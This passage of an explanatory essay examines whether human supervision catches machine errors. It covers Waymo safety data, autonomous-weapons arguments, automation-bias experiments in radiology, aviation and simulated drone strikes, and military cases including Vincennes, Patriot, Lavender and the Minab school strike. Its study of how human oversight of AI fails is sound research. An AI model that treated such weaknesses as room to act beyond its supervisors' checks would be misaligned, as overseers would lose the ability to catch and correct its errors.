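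Waymo has published more recent figures, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. They show 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, almost the same as the 81 per cent that Teoh and colleagues found. But the crash rates used to calculate these percentages are very different.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Humans (Teoh and colleagues) | Waymo cars (Teoh and colleagues) | Humans (Waymo) | Waymo cars (Waymo) |
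|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 1.49 | 0.28 | 3.77 | 0.67 |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 0.31 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 0.39 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 0 | 3.25 | 0.52 |

Waymo raises the human rate to allow for unreported injuries. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues did neither, but they left out minor injuries that the police would probably not have been called to. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times theirs, so the size of the advantage there depends heavily on the method, though it is large either way, at 76 or 90 per cent.

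Human drivers are also an easy standard in some respects, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. Many people also drive old cars. According to Waymo, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles allowed for this by using only recent models, and still found 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The two studies and Waymo's update all exclude motorways.

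These comparisons cannot yet show how many deaths the cars prevent. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in 50 million miles is close to what luck alone could produce. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had only three over that distance, average drivers would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

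The findings also apply only to Waymo, because its competitors don't publish enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage data because it compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, so it covers every company that reports to the federal government. Its results are consistent with Waymo's lower share of crashes at junctions, but this method cannot show whether a company's cars crash less often.

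Jonathan Adkins, the head of GHSA, an association of US state road-safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo makes a related point, citing a model from the research institute RAND Corporation in which releasing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. The model is persuasive if the first cars are safer and their crashes do not stop the programme. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe ended its programme, and Waymo's competitor Cruise stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

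### What Waymo's remote staff can do

When a Waymo car meets something unusual, such as an unclear road closure, it can request information from a remote agent. The agent can view the car's camera feeds and answer a question or suggest a route, but the software keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues therefore describe the service in *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Data* as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely".

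If a child runs into the road, the car has to brake before any remote agent could look at the picture. The agents handle less urgent problems, usually while the car is stopped or moving slowly. Their help may still prevent some crashes, and Waymo says it is part of why the service could expand safely. The crash rates therefore reflect both the cars and their remote staff. Federal crash data don't separate the two, and Teoh and colleagues recommend that the data at least distinguish remote driving from remote advice.

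Waiting for the agents can cause trouble. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but some asked the agents for confirmation first. So many requests came in at once that the answers were slow, and the stopped taxis added to the congestion.

### Soldiers without fear or anger

If removing the driver can make roads safer, removing the soldier might make war less deadly for civilians. Ronald Arkin made this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expects robots to behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

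Arkin relies partly on a 2006 survey in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants or needlessly damaging their property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment, which supports his view that emotion is part of the cause.

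A robot has no such anger. It also has no life of its own to protect, so it can hold its fire for longer, much as Auto GCAS can wait longer than a human safety pilot. Arkin adds that robots could combine information from more sensors than a soldier can, and would be less prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit what they see to what they expect. He cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working beside soldiers could also report crimes the soldiers committed. He proposes keeping the robots within the law with an "ethical governor", a program that blocks any shot that breaks its rules. The US government has likewise told other states that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians.

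The argument is strongest for killings that begin in panic or revenge. It is weaker for those that begin with bad information, because a machine that cannot panic will still hit the wrong house if it has the wrong coordinates. An army would also have to choose to program its robots to hold fire when a target is uncertain. Commanders might not accept losing expensive machines, or soldiers who depend on them, while the robots wait. Fear can also restrain people, as Payne suggests it restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

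### Why targeting is harder to measure

Everyone agrees that the rescue systems should keep an F-16 from hitting a hillside or two airliners from colliding, and a doctor can check from a defibrillator's recording whether a shock was justified. Engineers can therefore count false alarms and misses, change the settings and count again, as Moss and colleagues did with defibrillators. Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers took a lot of work, but it too relied on agreement that crashes are bad and on police records of 900,509 crash involvements by human drivers.

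Targeting has no comparable record. An army may never learn whether the man it killed was a fighter, and it has reasons not to investigate closely. Armies don't publish how many people their soldiers wrongly kill per attack, so Arkin's comparison has no human benchmark. Investigators who know all the facts may still disagree about whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive. Unlike a hillside, an enemy who learns what a robot looks for will hide from it or trick it into shooting civilians.

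The people who bear the risk also differ. A patient can agree to a defibrillator and later ask a doctor to switch it off, for instance when she is dying and no longer wants to be revived. Pedestrians never agreed to driverless cars, but they benefit if the cars hit fewer people than human drivers do. Civilians near a target have no say over the weapon and may gain nothing from the attack.

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues make a similar distinction in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, though they are more concerned with responsibility and dignity than with measurement. They think it is hard to say what ethical barrier remains if highly autonomous vehicles are demonstrably safe enough. For weapons, they say, safety and effectiveness would not be enough if responsibility is non-negotiable. They also note that radio barely works under water, so an underwater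 vehicle may have to act alone or not at all.

Some weapons have a goal almost as clear as that of a rescue system like Auto GCAS, such as a gun that shoots down incoming shells over an empty sea. Arkin later restricted his proposal to narrow missions, such as finding snipers or clearing buildings, and supported a moratorium on use until the machines could meet his standard. An army could test a targeting program for such a mission without arming it, by recording what it would have attacked and comparing that with what soldiers did and what investigators found. This would be worth doing, but when nobody learned who the target was, it would show only whether the program agreed with the soldiers.

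## Do human supervisors catch the machine's errors?

Waiting for a person is worth the delay only if that person stops errors the machine would otherwise make. A supervisor can fail to do so by acting on a wrong alert, as when a crew fires at a missile that exists only on a screen, or by overlooking something the machine did not flag. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Both are forms of automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine. Errors of omission tend to be harder to prevent, because a wrong alert gives the supervisor something to examine.

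### Cancers that the software missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from England's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later, the readers looked at the same 60 with commercial AI software that marked suspicious areas and scored them out of 100. The researchers had chosen many cases that the software got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and marked healthy tissue in another 14.

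On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent when they worked alone to 39 per cent when they used the software. A typical reader therefore went from catching about ten of these cancers to catching only five or six.

Wrong marks did not cause the same harm. Among the healthy women whose mammograms the software wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with AI and 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which the software's marks carried scores of 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers found something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

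We would also expect both changes if the readers had simply become less willing to recall anyone for more tests. Everyone read without AI first, so the design can't fully separate the software's effect from that of a second reading. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data explained the mechanism, because readers looked less closely at cancers the software had missed. But the rates were 0.47 and 0.44 fixations a second, a difference that seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and judged it differently. Alberdi (2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" can hide such differences in cause and lead to remedies that don't work.

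*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues) reports a 2023 German and Dutch experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The AI was simulated, and the experiment is now dated as a test of AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

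| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Only five people were in that group, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Radiologists in a more recent Milan study deferred less, following deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

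### Why attention and skill fade

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts that nobody knew how to automate. These are mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

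People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge cited earlier research suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher on visual search quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer, and puts the prevalence of breast cancer in North American screening at about 0.4 per cent.

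Taking over is also hard because skills fade without practice, and the better the machine works, the less practice the operator gets. When the machine hands over control, something unusual has happened and the operator needs more skill than normal, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

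She also saw a problem that more training would not solve. If a computer has the job because it decides faster or better than people, its supervisor cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

A more reliable machine can make the system safer even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a machine errs once in 100 decisions and an alert supervisor catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 20 in every 10,000 decisions go wrong. If an improved machine errs once in 1,000 decisions and its bored supervisor catches only 30 per cent of the errors, seven in 10,000 go wrong. The system is safer, but the supervisor now catches three errors in 10,000 decisions instead of 80.

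Checking can also be unpleasant work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to look for mistakes in an AI's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops were small, and marking tests is not a matter of life and death, but the same instruction to check everything is common where lives are at stake.

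The best-known evidence that AI may weaken doctors' skills comes from four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors did there without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

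The study was observational, so differences between the patients in the two periods may explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The doctors may instead have lost the habit of looking for growths themselves because they got used to waiting for the software to point them out. Although the effect on patients whose growths were missed would be the same, a lost habit would be easier to regain than a lost skill.

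Some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of where they were without the usual displays. A supervisor who never touches the controls depends most on these thinking skills.

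### Doctors who ask a language model

A radiologist can check the marks on a mammogram against the image itself, but a doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis gets a fluent argument, which may be harder to doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, posted as a preprint in 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult a model's advice. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

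The doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and the others scored 73.3 per cent. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the overall difference. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to assess its output critically, and they could have ignored the advice. They knew that language models make mistakes, but not which of the six answers to doubt. The trial was small and used written cases, so the doctors could not examine a patient and notice that the diagnosis didn't fit.

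### Wrong instructions in a cockpit

In the classic experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) had 80 American undergraduates steer a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, the students had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of them had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the computer could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The computer gave no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for another six.

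Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same experiment, gives the average number of events that students in each group handled properly.

| Type of event | Number | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer gave correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Computer gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Computer gave wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the totals) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

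Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without one. They followed its wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, even though gauges they knew to be perfect contradicted it. On average, they underestimated the computer, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent.

Students with the computer did better over all 100 events, according to the table in the 1999 article. The abstract's claim that students without it did better is true only of the 12 events on which the computer failed. Students with the computer gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and about six fewer on the other 12. If mistakes on those 12 events had been about twice as serious as mistakes on the other 88, the computer would have done more harm than good. So the value of such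 a system depends on which errors people stop catching, as well as how many.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the professional pilots of five other signs that would confirm a real fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In research on professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared. A supervisor's account of what she checked may therefore be unreliable evidence in an investigation.

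Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow the machine's wrong instructions or to miss events it did not announce. Training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unannounced events.

### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated a drone operator's decision. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistake could kill children. The robot said that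 it could be wrong, but nobody told participants that its opinions were random.

The first experiment had 135 participants from a university sample. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing. In the second experiment, 423 online participants changed their identification in 67.3 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect.

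When a person and an adviser judge independently and disagree about a choice between two options, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so giving way to it was reasonable and not simply careless. Their rating was wrong, but they had little chance to correct it because they never learned whether any answer was right.

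Participants sometimes kept their answer when the machine disagreed. Those who did had initially been more confident in it, at about 66 out of 100 compared with 49 for those who changed theirs. Participants were also less likely to reverse a judgement that the target was a civilian than one that it was an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. This tendency made the group slightly safer for civilians, but no better at telling them from enemies.

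Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports a much larger survey, which tested whether knowing about AI makes people more careful. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and in most rounds participants could change their answer. Among people with the least background in AI, 20 per cent changed their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent of those with a little more background and 16 per cent of those with the most.

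Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, the differences are modest, and few people were near the top of the scale, with only 25 answering both factual questions about AI correctly. The figures also count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. In practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the survey measures willingness to defer better than it measures failure to catch errors.

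Future US Army officers changed their answers only about 60 per cent as often as members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The paper gives the rate of changed answers as 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public in one place, and 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in another, but the ratio is similar in both.

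Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Members of the public responded to neither the level of testing nor the type of adviser.

This is some of the more encouraging evidence about supervisors. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI may partly explain the result, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets had better reason to trust their own judgement, since they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. If that is why they held firm, teaching supervisors about AI will help less than keeping them good at the task. The cadets were also still students, and they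 worked at a computer for course credit, with no lives at stake.

### When people reject good advice

Distrusting every machine would prevent automation bias, but supervisors would then reject many correct decisions, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In a 2015 paper with that title, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person. In a deadly example from 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

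Practising doctors also underuse good advice from machines. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, partly because they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion. In a 2024 trial with GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored about 92 per cent.

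So doctors accept wrong advice in some experiments and ignore right advice in others. Both can be true of the same person, because what matters is whether she can tell the two apart. Suppose the machine errs in a share *e* of yes-or-no decisions. The supervisor overrides a share *u* of its errors and, wrongly, a share *w* of its correct decisions. If all mistakes are equally bad, she improves the results only when

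*eu* > (1 − *e*)*w*.

If a machine errs in 2 per cent of cases and its human supervisor catches 60 per cent of those errors, she prevents 120 mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. But if she also overrides 2 per cent of its correct decisions, she adds 196 mistakes. Patients would then be better off without her, even though she catches most of the machine's errors. Wrongful overrides need to be very rare when the machine is good, because so many more of its decisions are correct.

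A human supervisor who wrongly stops many justified launches may still be worth having if a wrongful launch is far worse than a missed one, but in missile defence a missed launch is often the worse mistake.

### Better than the doctor, or better than both?

AI does help many professionals. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* compared readings of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without AI. With AI, the readers more reliably rated cancers as more suspicious than healthy tissue. According to MedImaging's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, the 12 radiologists' average sensitivity, specificity (the share of healthy women they cleared) and reading time did not change. Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

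Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women at Swedish screening clinics, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025. AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. The clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women this way, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. False alarms hardly increased. Any automation bias these radiologists had did not outweigh the benefits of using AI.

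Such results warrant caution because an earlier generation of software also looked promising. American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms, and insurers paid for it. Years later, as Pesapane recounts, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

Even the Swedish trial shows only that radiologists do better with AI than without it, which doesn't establish that they do better than the AI would alone. Suppose a doctor gets 70 per cent of cases right alone, the AI gets 90 per cent right alone, and the two together get 80 per cent right. In a trial that compares the doctor with and without AI, this would count as a success, even though the AI does better without the doctor. To show that both are needed, researchers have to show that the two together do better than either does alone.

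In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, the results pointed towards a gain.

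The result also depended on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people were better, the team tended to outperform both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is wrong. The result is discouraging for supervision, because armies and hospitals want these machines largely for tasks where they expect the machines to outperform people.

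The AI in those experiments is now old, and the average covers many ordinary tasks, done by students and online volunteers as well as professionals. Newer systems are more accurate, which by itself would make it harder for a person to improve on their decisions. They may also explain their reasons better, which could help the person spot mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing.

Average accuracy also leaves out the errors that critics of autonomous weapons fear most, such as a faulty system attacking the wrong targets all along a front. A supervisor who prevented such an attack might be worth having even if she slightly worsened the results on ordinary days. An experiment with 60 mammograms or 12 simulated drone strikes can't show whether a supervisor would prevent one.

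## What has human approval meant in military operations?

Experiments on supervision leave out enemies, superior officers and real deaths. Inquiries into real operations cover all three, and some also show what the person who approved an attack knew, how long they had to decide, and whether they could realistically have refused. In one of the best-documented accidents, in 1988, the crew of an American cruiser misread data that were largely correct. In another, in 2003, Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong.

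### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988, USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The Iranian air force used the same airfield and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the cruiser's radar and combat system. The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily in its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. The crew took it for an F-14 descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

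The crew made two important mistakes. An operator who queried the aircraft's transponder left his equipment set to the range of the airfield, so he may have picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided, a crewman reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. Rogers was following the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude.

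The inquiry into the USS Vincennes's 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 does not support Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's description of a crew rejecting the machine's identification of a civilian aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. It supplied accurate measurements, which people had to interpret. According to the 1988 Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame*, at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly.

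Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, but General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, judged that he really had less than a minute to decide. He was free to refuse and had already done so once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away. His adviser wanted to fire, but Rogers waited because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. Waiting didn't help, because the aircraft kept coming and did not answer the ship's warnings, about half of which went out on a military frequency.

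Crist thought that the final report that the aircraft was diving may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because he thought the crew would have treated even an unidentified aircraft as hostile if it kept approaching. If Crowe was right, reading the altitude correctly might not have saved the airliner, since the rules favoured firing unless something ruled out a threat. Those rules were a response to a 1987 attack in which an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Washington then made clear to commanders that they need not wait for an attack before shooting, and the Navy reprimanded the *Stark*'s captain for failing to defend his ship. After Flight 655 was shot down, Crist issued a mild letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn.

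### One minute to doubt the computer

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, using generic criteria that British investigators considered too loose for the threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the failure of the Tornado's friend-or-foe identification system had contributed to the shootdown. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

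The crew could therefore have refused, and refusing would probably have worked, but they would have had to go against their training. In the F-18 shootdown eleven days later, nobody meant to approve a shot.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had fitted the system to its operators, explains why the crew had so little reason to doubt the system. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but operator training did not cover this. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

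The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In 2003, however, Patriot faced nine missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to one for every 20,500 flights, but they made up two of the eleven engagements by American units. A crew that knew only the rate per flight would trust nearly every alarm. Knowing the share of engagements would give it reason to hesitate, but a general habit of distrust could also have cost lives, because Patriot engaged all nine real missiles and almost certainly stopped them all.

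The crews needed outside information and had little. The board found that identification equipment had performed badly in exercises for years without anyone fixing it, and that poor communications could leave a battery "very much alone". For Patriot itself, the board mainly recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

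In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call published *"Lavender"*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about a program of that name, which used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants at its peak. Other officers and programs then located the suspects, often at home with their families.

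One officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. This check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but it can't catch a civilian man who has the same name as a fighter or uses a fighter's old phone. The officers said the program had marked civilian men for both of these reasons.

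They put the error rate at about 10 per cent. This figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war, after which the army approved wide use of the list. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but that isn't a count of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the sample may not have represented the rest. The true rate could be higher, since the check presumably relied on some of the same intelligence as the program, and the definition of a militant was uncertain.

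The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could lawfully attack, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both the officers and the military say that the database existed and that people approved the strikes. They disagree about what the approval involved, and the military has published no records that would settle the question. Several officers described similar practices, which is better evidence than one officer's account, but they spoke anonymously and may have known only their own units.

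If the officers' account is accurate, an officer could reject a name but had almost nothing on which to base a rejection. They also described superiors who kept demanding more targets. An officer who spent an hour on each name would have found more errors and approved far fewer strikes, and his commanders would have noticed the drop in strikes before they noticed the errors he caught.

### A school in the wrong database

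On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. According to a Bloomberg investigation reported in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Trump administration at first blamed Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

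The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show walls separating it from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. Officials told Bloomberg that American analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility when the war began.

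American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. They planned the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the system helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons for them. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said that work on target lists that used to take staff hours took minutes. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which the administration had cut, reviewed the Minab school site.

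Egypt Independent reported that the inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was continuing. Bloomberg's sources say that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI, but without the report, outsiders cannot tell how much weight they gave to each.

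The evidence about AI's part varies in strength:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Planners used AI-supported software to prepare the campaign's targets | Senior officials have confirmed it publicly |
| The targeting database still listed the school as a military site | Several news organisations report it from unnamed officials |
| Staff relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials told Bloomberg; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
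| An AI system chose the school by itself | No published evidence |

Accounts conflict on the role of Claude, a language model that worked with Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school. Semafor's March article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. It adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images.

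Three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Bloomberg's sources, who say that staff relied on the software to catch outdated information. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were so routine that no one took them seriously, or if they appeared in a different program from the one staff relied on.

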